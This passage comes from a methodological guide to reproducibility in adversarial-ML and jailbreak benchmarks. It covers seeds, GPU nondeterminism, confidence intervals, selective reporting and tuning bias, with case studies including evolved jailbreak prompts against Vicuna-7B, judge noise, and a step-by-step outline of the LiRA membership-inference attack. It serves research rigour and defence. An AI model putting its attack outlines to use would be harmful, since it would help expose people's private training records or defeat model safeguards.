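| Attack search | The starting point and the candidates that the attack tries |
| Response sampling | The words that a language model picks |
| Judging | The verdicts of a model judge at a temperature above zero |

Randomness in the steps after training can change scores a great deal. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), models answered each jailbreak prompt ten times. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge's scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

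*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) ran an automated search for security flaws with five seeds and compared two methods of grouping the states the search had visited. The first method averaged 4.6 findings per seed and the second 1.8, but a single seed produced 16 of the first method's 23 findings. On the other four seeds, the first method averaged 1.75, and the second apparently did too. The study also reports that the average settled after three or four seeds. This is weak evidence that five seeds were enough, because a running average moves less as runs accumulate.

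If each step has its own seed, researchers can find out where the variation comes from. For example, they can train one target and repeat only the search, or keep the attack's output and repeat only the judging.

### What a seed does not fix

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Some GPU operations add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. No seed could reproduce this variation, but researchers could switch it off and lose about 15% in speed. Switching it off makes results reproducible only on GPUs of the same type. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*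 (2024) points out that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy and still give very different predictions.

A tiny rounding difference can change a language model's answer, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). If two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and this changes the text that follows. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Across the 12 set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers. The test has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moved the score by 3.3 points.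 On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation with the 16-bit format was 1.04 points.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the order in which parallel threads do their work, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the usual cause is changing batch size. When the lab's researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. The order of the sums changes with the batch size, which on a hosted service depends on how many other customers are sending requests. Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation because their experiments also varied the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) concludes that seeds control sampling, but that removing the remaining variation requires software whose results don't depend on the batch.

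Outputs also vary at temperature zero in attack experiments. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, sent 700 jailbreak prompts a second time at temperature zero, and 6.3% of the responses changed. Their model judge, also at temperature zero, gave a different verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls. Monteuuis and colleagues saw no such changes with their judges, so benchmark developers have to check their own judge.

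A company can also replace a hosted model without changing the model's name, so a paper should give the model's dated version, if there is one, and the dates of the test. Even then, nobody can rerun an attack on a model that the company has withdrawn.

### More runs or more test examples

Extra runs and extra test examples reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose each of *R* runs tests an attack on the same *N* examples. If runs and examples are random samples, the variance of the average success rate is approximately

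σ<sub>run</sub>² / *R* + σ<sub>example</sub>² / *N* + σ<sub>rest</sub>² / (*RN*)

Here σ<sub>run</sub> measures how much whole runs differ, σ<sub>example</sub> how much examples differ in difficulty, and σ<sub>rest</sub> the remaining chance variation in single outcomes. Adding runs doesn't shrink the σ<sub>example</sub> term, and adding examples doesn't shrink the σ<sub>run</sub> term.

In an invented case with a success rate of 50%, let the three standard deviations be 4, 39 and 31 points.

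| Runs | Examples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 3.8 points |
| 30 | 200 | 2.9 points |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.5 points |
| 30 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

Using ten times as many examples helps more here than doing ten times as many runs, although both produce ten times as many outcomes. With a less stable attack, the extra runs would help more.

The claim determines which terms count. If it concerns only the 200 requests in a benchmark, the difficulty of those requests is part of what is being measured, so the second term drops out. A company that wants to know how safe its deployed model is doesn't need to retrain it with other seeds, but a claim that one attack is stronger than another on models of a certain type does require retraining.

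### How little three runs say

Three runs are common in this field, and GraphIP-Bench used them too. With *n* runs whose scores have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual 95% interval for the true mean is

*m* ± *t* · *s* / √*n*

where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs *t* is 4.30, so the interval is ± 4.30 · *s* / √3, or about 2.5 standard deviations on either side. The last column below assumes a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

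| Runs | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width if *s* = 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 | 41.3 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 2.2 |

If an attack averages 60% over three runs with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the 95% confidence interval for its true mean is about 49% to 71%. Many papers print "60 ± 4.6" instead, using the standard deviation. With three runs, a range calculated this way contains the true mean only about 77% of the time. If the number after the sign is the standard error, *s* / √3, that falls to 58%. A paper has to state whether the number is the half-width of a confidence interval, the standard deviation or the standard error.

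The interval is so wide because three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. Under the same assumptions, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to more than six times the measured one. Three similar scores are therefore poor evidence that an attack is stable.

The formula assumes that the runs are an independent random sample of the runs the claim is about, and that their scores are roughly normally distributed. Three attack searches on one trained target are not independent samples of the attack's performance on newly trained targets. Scores are not normally distributed when some runs collapse or when many scores are close to 0% or 100%. For the search that found 16 flaws with one seed, the formula gives an interval from about −4 to 13 findings per seed, although the number of findings can't be negative. In such cases the individual results are more informative than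 any interval.

As with shared test examples, using the same trained targets makes two attacks easier to compare. Suppose attack A scores 62%, 55% and 69% on three targets, and attack B scores 58%, 52% and 64% on the same three. Their separate intervals, 62 ± 17 and 58 ± 15, largely overlap. But A leads by 4, 3 and 5 points, and the interval for that lead is 4 ± 2.5. This works only because both attacks were run on the same targets, so giving both attacks seed 1 doesn't pair their runs if they use random numbers in different ways.

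### Picking favourable seeds

If researchers run ten seeds and report only the best three, the reported average goes up even if the method is no better than its rival. For normally distributed scores, the best three of ten lie on average 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, so their average is about 1.07 standard deviations too high, or 4.9 points when *s* = 4.6 points. The three selected scores also tend to lie closer together than three chosen at random, which makes the inflated result look more stable.

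Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, tested how often this trick would fool a reader. They studied differentially private training, which defends against attacks such as membership inference by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise at every training step. A smaller privacy budget, ε, requires more noise and gives stronger privacy.

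They fine-tuned the same image classifier with 500 seeds at each of several privacy budgets. They then drew ten of the 500 results at random, presented the best three as a "proposed method", and used three other random draws as the baseline. Both sets came from the same training method, so every win for the proposal was false. They repeated this 1,000 times and counted wins under two rules. Under the first, the proposal wins if its mean minus one standard deviation exceeds the baseline's mean plus one standard deviation. The second requires a *p*-value below 0.05 on a paired *t*-test, which divides the average difference between paired runs by the standard error of that difference.

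| Privacy budget ε | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | False wins, first rule | False wins, *t*-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.02 | 345 | 141 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 357 | 153 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 382 | 174 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 397 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 402 | 191 |

The *t*-test more than halves the number of false wins, but still leaves about three to four times the 50 that Bao and Bindschaedler would expect without selection. Only about 25 of those 50 would favour the proposal, since the test can err in either direction. No test on the three chosen runs can fully correct for the selection, because it leaves out the other seven runs.

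Bao and Bindschaedler conclude that private training is more open to this abuse, but the counts support that only weakly. Both rules compare differences with the spread, so a larger spread alone wouldn't change how often they accept a false gain. The size of the false gain does grow, from about 0.02 points without privacy to 0.25 points at ε = 0.5.

Researchers should fix the seeds before the test and report all of them, except when a model is privately trained on sensitive records. The privacy guarantee depends on noise that an attacker can't predict, so publishing the seed breaks the guarantee. Choosing a seed by its results also breaks it. Publishing the seed does no harm for a benchmark model trained on public data.

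### Significance, effect size and new settings

For honest comparisons, Bao and Bindschaedler combine the paired *t*-test with an effect size, Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

*d* = (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>) / √((*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>²) / 2)

One rule of thumb for the number of runs needed to detect a real difference at least 80% of the time is *n* ≈ 16 / *d*², where *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations. A difference of one standard deviation needs about 16 runs, and half a standard deviation needs about 64. The rule breaks down for very large differences. At *d* = 4 it gives a single run, which is too few to calculate a spread.

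Bao and Bindschaedler used this framework, mostly with three runs per result, to re-examine 11 methods for private training that claimed record results. One method, which trains on several altered copies of each image, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.68% to 77.79% (*d* = 12.2, *p* = 0.002). Three runs are plenty for an effect of that size. A new way of limiting each record's influence scored 94.77% on one network, against 94.71% for the standard way (*p* = 0.52). On another network it did worse, scoring 95.05% against 97.34%. The standard way's 97.34% was a new record, which they had set by accident.

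All 11 methods reproduced in their original settings, but only seven delivered their full improvement on other datasets, networks or privacy budgets. That count may be too high, because it includes a fine-tuning method that, on three new datasets, did no better than retraining the last layer, and whose own test gave *p* = 0.67. Another of the seven is earlier work by Bao.

Three of the four papers that had reported a single run fell short, compared with one of the seven that had reported several. This is consistent with the idea that carelessness about repeating runs goes with fragile results, but 11 papers are too few to establish it. Running more seeds in the original setting would also not have revealed that a method works on only one kind of network. In one comparison, a method based on hand-crafted image features led a rival by 4.1 points at ε = 1 and trailed it by 6.3 at ε = 8. Both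 differences had *p*-values below 0.01, but each applies only to the privacy budget at which it was measured.

### The LiRA membership attack, rerun twelve times

A stable average can hide unstable verdicts on individual records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, trained the same membership attack three times on the same data with different seeds, and the three versions flagged largely different members. The most thorough test of this problem concerns LiRA, a strong attack from 2022. It works as follows:

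1. Train many shadow models, which are surrogates that imitate the target, on random halves of a dataset.
2. For each record, collect the confidence *p* that each shadow model gives to the correct class, and convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
3. Fit one normal curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. Calculate how much better the first curve explains the target's value than the second does. This is the likelihood ratio.
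5. Flag the record as a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for each set-up, and each record was in the training data of 128 of them. Each model then served once as the target, with the other 255 as shadows. They ran the tests on three image datasets and one dataset of shopping records.

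The first change was to how the owner trains the target. The original LiRA experiments used models that were far more confident on their training data than on new data. On CIFAR-10, the average loss on test images was 71 times that on training images. Standard measures against overfitting cut this ratio to 1.88, and starting from a pre-trained network cut it to 1.36. Accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and 97.0%, respectively, and the share of members that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7% and 0.5%.

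The re-evaluation's second change was to set the threshold at the median of the thresholds from the other 255 models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Evaluators usually set it using the target's scores on records whose membership they already know, which a real attacker wouldn't. With about 25,000 non-members, a rate of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false positives. A threshold set on the target itself therefore produces none, and every record it flags is a member by construction, whereas a threshold from other models can flag non-members.

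Third, the re-evaluation dropped the assumption that half of all candidate records are members. If members make up a share π of the candidates, the share of flagged records that really are members (the precision) is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The table gives the average precision on CIFAR-10 with the realistic thresholds. With thresholds set on the target, every entry would be 100%.

| Training of the target | 50% members | 10% members | 1% members |
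|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| With measures against overfitting | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Also starting from a pre-trained network | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

In the middle row, the false-positive rate averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. One target with a rate of about 7.5%, and the other 255 close to zero, would produce roughly these figures. If so, the attack usually does better than the average rate suggests and occasionally fails completely. For an attacker who pools the flagged records from all 256 targets, precision at 1% members would be only about 6%, not 66.5%. A list of all 256 results would show whether a single target caused the spread.

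### Why LiRA's rankings were steadier than its flagged sets

To test reproducibility, Jebreel and colleagues ran the whole CIFAR-10 procedure twelve times with different seeds but the same training data, test data and settings. They measured agreement as the number of records flagged in every run divided by the number flagged in at least one. Agreement averaged 49.8% for two runs and was just under 7.6% for all twelve.

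The drop in agreement from two runs to twelve looks worse than it is. Unless an attack is perfectly stable, agreement will be lower across twelve runs, because each added run can only shrink the set of records flagged by every run and enlarge the set flagged by at least one. A typical run flagged about 1,550 of the 50,000 records, and 367 of those, nearly a quarter, appeared in all twelve runs. Random lists of this size would share practically no records. But the other three quarters were missing from at least one rerun, so a single run is a poor basis for deciding which people's records need protection.

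The researchers also ranked the records by the difference between the median likelihood ratio for models that had trained on the record and the median for models that hadn't. The next table compares flagged sets with the top of this ranking, matched so that about the same number of records appears in all twelve runs.

| Selection | Agreement of two runs | Records in all 12 runs | Records in at least one run | Agreement of 12 runs |
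|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at a 0.001% false-positive rate | 49.8% | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% |
| Top 2.24% of the ranking | 58.0% | 368 | 2,280 | 16.1% |
| Flagged at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 52.1% | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% |
| Top 10.38% of the ranking | 72.0% | 2,749 | 8,101 | 33.9% |

Over all records, the rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.835. The set of flagged records varies more between runs, partly because a small change can move a record across the threshold. Of the records that dropped out of the top 1% in one run, about 70% were still in its top 3%. At very low false-positive rates, the threshold also varies between runs because it depends on a few extreme non-members.

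The comparison also favours the ranking because the ranking used medians over all 256 models, whereas a record counted as flagged if the attack detected it in just one of the 128 models trained on it. Some of the ranking's stability therefore comes from averaging. Requiring more detections did not make the flagged sets much more stable, however. Among records that the attack never wrongly flagged in a run, agreement over twelve runs was 1.9% when one detection was required and at most about 3.2% when two to five were required. When 64 were required, no record appeared in all twelve runs.

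The set of the 50 highest-ranked records was also unstable, with only 3.8% agreement over twelve runs. An auditor who wants a dependable list has to choose a larger one or combine several runs. Combining runs is slow: training 256 models took about 29 hours, so twelve repetitions take about two weeks on the same equipment. The results also come from one attack on fairly small models. They don't show that any particular deployed model is safe, since a record that only some training runs expose may still be exposed in the model the owner released.

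### Noise from the attack and noise from the judge

Rerunning a jailbreak test can change both the attack's prompts and the judge's verdicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed separated these two effects in August 2026. Their search evolved jailbreak prompts over 30 generations. They ran it three times, with independent seeds, on 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and about 74% of the attempts succeeded.

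They compared the lists of successes by their correlation, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.926 when the judge graded the same responses again and 0.620 when they ran the attack again. At a success rate of 74%, a correlation of 0.926 means that about 3 of 100 requests get a different verdict, and 0.620 means that about 15 have a different outcome. Most of the variation between attack runs came from the attack, since correcting for the judge's noise would raise the correlation only from 0.620 to about 0.67.

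Here, another run of the search would be more useful than another round of grading. The judge may still be consistently wrong, which the 0.926 does not measure. In a random sample of responses on which the judge's verdicts were unanimous, a human annotator agreed with the judge only 79% of the time.

The attack noise changed the study's main conclusion. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether different safeguards fail on the same requests, which would make stacking them less useful. Excluding one safeguard that blocked nearly everything, correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Two runs of the attack without any safeguard were similarly correlated, at 0.620, largely because some requests are easier than others. Without this baseline, the correlations between safeguards would have looked like evidence of shared weaknesses.

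Two runs were not enough to measure the baseline correlation between runs. On Llama-2-7b-chat, where only about 15% of attempts succeeded, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run had correlations of 0.237 and 0.171 with the first two, which lowered the average to 0.304. Eight pairs of safeguards exceeded that average.

An earlier version of the study also had a fault in its seeds. The search used the same random stream against every safeguard, so two safeguards that didn't affect the search received identical prompts, and their results agreed for a reason unrelated to how they work. Attacks can be compared more precisely when they share a trained target, but reusing the search's random numbers across defences can create false agreement between them.

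### What to report

A benchmark should fix its seeds in advance, with a separate one for each random step, and publish them. It should also publish each run's score and its outcome on every test example. Readers can then calculate paired differences, spot a single extreme run and choose their own interval. In the summary, the paper should give the number of runs, the mean, the standard deviation and a 95% interval. It should also say which steps it repeated, because "ten seeds" can mean ten trained targets or ten searches on one target.

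The number of runs should depend on the size of the difference to be claimed. A few trial runs give a rough standard deviation. If it is 4.6 points, an interval of ± 2 points needs about 23 runs. A paper with only three runs can still report them, but it shouldn't rank methods whose scores differ by less than the interval for that difference.

Researchers need to set a rule for failed runs before they see any scores. If a machine loses power, they can repeat the run with the same seed and report the repeat. If an attack finishes without finding anything, or a surrogate model collapses, the run is a valid result and belongs in the average. Crashes can be harder to classify, but an attack that runs out of memory on large targets has failed on them, and leaving out those runs would make it look better than it is.

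For a hypothetical attack, such a report could read: "We ran one search on each of twelve targets, using seeds 0 to 11, which we fixed before the test. The mean success rate was 61.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points and a 95% interval of 58.3% to 64.1%. The search with seed 7 found no successful prompt for 91 of the 200 requests, and we included its result in these figures. A power cut stopped the search with seed 9, and we restarted it."

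## Tuning reports: what was searched, on which data and how often

Most attacks and defences have settings, such as step size or the number of restarts, that researchers tune by trying several values and keeping those that score best. This can bias a comparison if researchers try more values for one method than for its rival. It can also bias the comparison if they choose settings by their scores on the test data, because part of the winning score is then luck, as it is when they run ten seeds and report the best three.

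Extra search on data separate from the test set makes an attack work better, but the comparison is still unfair because nobody knows how much the rival would have gained from the same effort. Choosing settings on the test data also adds a false gain that disappears on new data, even if all the settings are equally good.

### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose a team tries *K* settings with the same true score, and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Let *M* be the largest of the *K* noise values. For any positive number *t*,

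e<sup>*t*·E(*M*)</sup> ≤ E(e<sup>*tM*</sup>) ≤ *K* · e<sup>*t*²σ²/2</sup>

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because e<sup>*tM*</sup> is one of *K* positive terms and can't exceed their sum, and each term averages e<sup>*t*²σ²/2</sup>. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

E(*M*) ≤ ln *K* / *t* + *t*σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2 ln *K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln *K*). The best measured score therefore exceeds the true one by at most this amount on average. The exact average excess is lower and approaches this bound slowly as *K* grows.

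| Settings tried, *K* | Exact excess | σ√(2 ln *K*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 2.80σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

For a jailbreak with a true success rate of 60%, the standard deviation σ of the rate measured on 200 requests is about 3.5 points. If the noise were independent across settings, the highest score among 50 equally good settings would be 7.8 points too high on average.

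The settings' scores are usually correlated, because researchers test every setting on the same requests. An easy set of requests raises all 50 scores together without favoring any one setting. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess in the winning score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, it falls from 7.8 points to 3.5.

### A search that read its own test scores

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured both kinds of bias in their own program, Orcetra, which tries standard models with randomly chosen settings on a table of data and keeps the best. They compared it with two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra won on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

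Orcetra had two unfair advantages. It scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result, while the other systems chose a candidate using the training data and used the test data once. It also checked the time limit only between candidates, so a slow candidate could run far past it. Its median time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

In August 2026, Zhang and Zhao reported a rerun on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra now chose its model using validation data, an outside process enforced the deadline, and each system had an equal share of the processor.

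| Share of the 143 datasets won | Original protocol | Corrected protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 59.4% | 34.3% |
| FLAML | 11.2% | 28.0% |
| AutoGluon | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| Tie | 9.8% | 10.5% |

Orcetra's remaining leads over the other two are not statistically significant. The original comparison with FLAML gave a *p*-value of about 10<sup>−45</sup>, but a significance test can't detect a bias that favours the same system on every dataset.

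To isolate the effect of choosing on test data, Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches twice, choosing once by test score and once by validation score. Orcetra won on 37.5% of 104 datasets with the first rule and 32.7% with the second. They attribute most of the rest of the 25-point fall to unequal computing time. An accidental experiment supports this explanation. When they reran 131 datasets on a busier machine, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although its own score was identical on 117 of them. The other systems kept closer to the time limit, so they got less done.

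The cause of the 4.8-point difference is still uncertain because the figure comes from five datasets and no run changed only the time limit. In an earlier test at 30 seconds, Orcetra and FLAML had almost the same median time, but Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets. Neither explanation fully accounts for this result. The paper has placeholders for three figures, with a note that the corrected run is in progress, so the final numbers may change.

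### Why the formula overstated the bias

Before the rerun, Zhang and Zhao used σ√(2 ln *K*) with *K* = 40 to estimate how much accuracy Orcetra gained by choosing on test data. The formula gave 1.30 points, about five times the measured gain of 0.27.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the formula and the value of *K*. The formula gives an excess of 2.72σ for 40 candidates, but the corrected search tried a median of 16, for which the exact excess is 1.77σ. This alone would lower the estimate to about 0.85 points. Zhang and Zhao attribute the rest mainly to the shared test rows. If these were the only other cause, a correlation of about 0.9 between the candidates' scores would explain the remaining gap, which is plausible for models tested on the same data.

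Two further causes probably contributed. First, the candidates were not equally good, and a clearly better one is selected regardless of the noise. On two thirds of the classification datasets, both rules led to the same test score. Second, the formula compares the best test score with the average candidate's, whereas the measurement compares it with the score of the model chosen on validation data, which is usually better than average.

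A lead smaller than σ√(2 ln *K*) could result from selection, but subtracting that amount from a published score would usually overcorrect.

### Tuning in adversarial training

Comparisons between defences have also used unequal settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 papers that train image classifiers on attacked images. Training lasted between 30 and 300 passes through the data, and the papers used three different values of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

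Pang and colleagues then varied the weight decay while keeping the network the same. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for plain adversarial training and for TRADES, a method from 2019.

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads plain training by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. But if only plain training uses the better value, it beats TRADES by more than a point. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the lowest value in use, plain training reached only 46.43%.

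Researchers who tuned for ordinary accuracy would have missed this, because plain training's ordinary accuracy varied by less than 0.3 points across the three values. Using the same value for every method also favors some methods over others. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points for plain training but only 1.1 for a faster variant called FastAT.

These appear to be single runs, and Pang and colleagues seem to have used test images to choose which saved version of each network to report. The effect of weight decay on plain training is probably too large to be explained by either variation between runs or selection on test images, but TRADES's remaining lead is less certain.

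When to stop training is also a setting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust error, the share of test images that a network gets wrong under attack. With plain adversarial training, robust error fell to 43.2% partway through and rose to 51.4% by the end. TRADES had reported 43.4%, which was generally seen as a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. But that result used early stopping, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error reached 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping had an error of 42.3% under the attack from the TRADES paper.

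Early stopping therefore explains most of the reported improvement. Later results from Pang and colleagues suggest that TRADES keeps a small advantage when both methods use early stopping and the same weight decay.

Rice and colleagues also measured the gain from using test data to decide when to stop training. On a smaller network, stopping at the point with the lowest test error gave an error of 46.7%, while choosing the point with 1,000 separate images gave 46.9%. This false gain of 0.2 points is tiny compared with the 8 points gained by stopping early. Versions of a network saved a few passes apart probably make many of the same errors, so most of the noise in their scores is shared. An equal chance to stop early mattered far more here than the data used to choose the stopping point, but separate data is easy to set aside and removes the doubt.

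### Equal settings for transfer attacks

DI, a transfer attack from 2019, randomly resizes and pads the image before each step so that the result depends less on the quirks of the surrogate model. Several later attacks use other random changes and average over many altered copies at each step, but their papers compared them with a version of DI that used one copy per step.

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the number of copies matters. With one surrogate and one target, the 2021 attack VT used 20 copies and succeeded on 68.62% of images, while DI used one copy and succeeded on 65.38%. When DI also used 20 copies, it reached 76.46%, about 8 points above VT. When all five attacks of this type used the same number of copies, DI, the oldest, did best, while Admix, the newest, did poorly.

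Admix may have done worse because of a different choice, which was to reduce every attack in the comparison to its core idea. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) states that Admix also includes an older technique that rescales the image. Testing Admix without the rescaling is a fair test of its core idea, but not of the published attack.

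Li and colleagues searched over combinations of such techniques with one altered copy per step and 100 steps for each attack. They measured the targets' average accuracy, so lower is better for the attacker. Their best combination reached 42.42%. Replacing its momentum rule (how it carries earlier steps forward) with either of two others from different papers gave 42.45% and 42.46%, practically a tie. Adding Admix weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 44.11%, but the one-copy limit again left out part of the original method, because Admix normally averages over several copies.

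The number of steps also favors some attacks over others. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, attacks with momentum peaked within ten steps and could then get worse, while other types needed more steps. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023) found that comparing attacks by running time instead of steps could change which looked better, and it recommends running each attack until its success rate levels off. Researchers also need a rule for when to stop an attack that peaks and then declines.

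The problem persists in newer work. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reran more than a hundred attacks. With ten steps each, the 2018 attack MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 38.3%, compared with 36.3% and 32.3% for two later attacks of the same general type. This casts doubt on the progress claimed for the later attacks, but ten steps may suit MI-FGSM better. The review also recommends reporting computing cost, because many recent attacks gain strength by processing more copies of each image.

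### Three tuning policies

A benchmark can run every method with its default settings, give each the same amount of hyperparameter search, or tune each until its results stop improving.

| Policy | What it measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults for all | What a user gets without tuning | Methods whose defaults happen to suit the data |
| Equal search for all | What a fixed amount of tuning achieves | Methods with few settings, or settings that hardly matter |
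| Best effort for each | How strong a method can become | Methods with many settings and expert supporters |

Default settings need no search and are easy to reproduce. *RobustBlack* (2024) left most settings of its ten transfer attacks at the values in public code and listed them, along with the number of model calls each attack made. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) kept rival attacks at the settings from their original papers for fairness. But when a paper proposes a new attack, using defaults tends to favour it. Its "defaults" are often values its inventors have just found to work on the same benchmark, while the older attacks have values chosen for other models. Defaults can also be poor, as in the ART library's version of APGD.

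Forcing the same settings on every method is a different and often worse policy. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) fixed one setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack at zero because the other attacks had no equivalent, although a higher value might have suited an attacker better. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions apply only to the chosen settings. In GraphIP-Bench, uniform settings may also have reduced a watermark's original accuracy.

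Equal search has to be defined in either trials or computing time, because a slower attack gets more time under the first definition and fewer trials under the second. The same number of trials also covers a smaller share of the combinations when an attack has more settings. With three possible values per setting, 20 trials can cover all 9 combinations of two settings but less than 3% of the 729 combinations of six. This is less unfair than the percentages suggest, because a good combination may be enough. Twenty random trials have a 64% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations, and 60 trials have a 95% chance.

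Best effort is the right policy for testing a defence, because a real attacker won't stop after 20 trials. Researchers may even choose the attack's settings on the test images. If a changed image within the limit fools a deterministic classifier, the model is vulnerable on that image, however many settings the team tried. But the attack's success rate on the test images would overstate how well the same settings work on new images. This exception also doesn't cover jailbreaks scored by an unreliable judge, because the judge's errors accumulate over trials.

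When ranking attacks, it is usually best to tune each one with the same amount of search and to report its results at default settings beside the tuned results. Publishing the validation score of every trial would also show readers whether a method was still improving when the search ended.

### Tuning against the target

Testing attack settings on the target takes queries. If the benchmark limits queries, these must count toward the limit. Otherwise, an attack that uses thousands of queries for tuning can appear to need very few.

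The rule matters most for transfer attacks, whose main advantage is that they need few queries. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) chose one setting by comparing success rates on black-box models, which stand in for unknown targets. An attacker who tried ten values on 1,000 images this way would send the target 10,000 queries.

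A tuning method can avoid the statistical bias and still exceed the attacker's limits. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) gives each image the step that fooled the target most often on all the other images, so an image's own result doesn't influence its step. It applies this rule to every attack. But an attacker would have to query the target with every image at every step, which takes 100,000 queries for 1,000 images and 100 steps. Setting LiRA's thresholds on the target's own scores is similarly unrealistic.

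Researchers can avoid using tuning queries on the target by tuning on other models. If they tune on the target, they should report those queries separately from the ones used in the attack. Tuning with 10,000 queries adds ten queries per image if the attacker then attacks 1,000 images, but 10,000 if the attacker wants to change only one.

### A model tuning report

A tuning report should show how much opportunity each method had to benefit from tuning. *BlackboxBench* (2023) is a good model for part of this because it lists every attack's chosen values and the maximum number of queries. Readers also need to know how the researchers chose those values.

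The following report covers an invented attack, which changes square patches of an image, and a simpler baseline. Each may query the target model up to 500 times per image, and the test set has 1,000 images. The researchers tuned the target before testing either attack, because an untuned target can change how the attacks rank.

| Item | New attack | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | 5 step sizes × 4 patch sizes × 4 schedules for shrinking the patch = 80 combinations | 5 patch sizes × 4 schedules = 20 combinations |
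| Trials | 20, drawn at random | 20, the whole space |
| Earlier designs tried on the same data | 6 | None |
| Selection data | 200 validation images, on a model that the team trained itself | Same |
| Selection rule | Highest success rate within 500 calls; fewer calls if tied | Same |
| Default values | Step 2/255, patch 10% of the image, steady shrinking | Patch 10%, steady shrinking |
| Chosen values | Step 4/255, patch 20%, halving | Patch 20%, halving |
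| Calls during tuning | 1.1 million to the team's own model, none to the target | 1.2 million to the team's own model, none to the target |
| Computing time for tuning | 3.4 GPU-hours | 3.1 GPU-hours |
| Validation success rate, chosen values | 68.5% | 63.0% |
| Test success rate, default values | 60.9% | 55.0% |
| Test success rate, chosen values | 64.2% | 61.5% |

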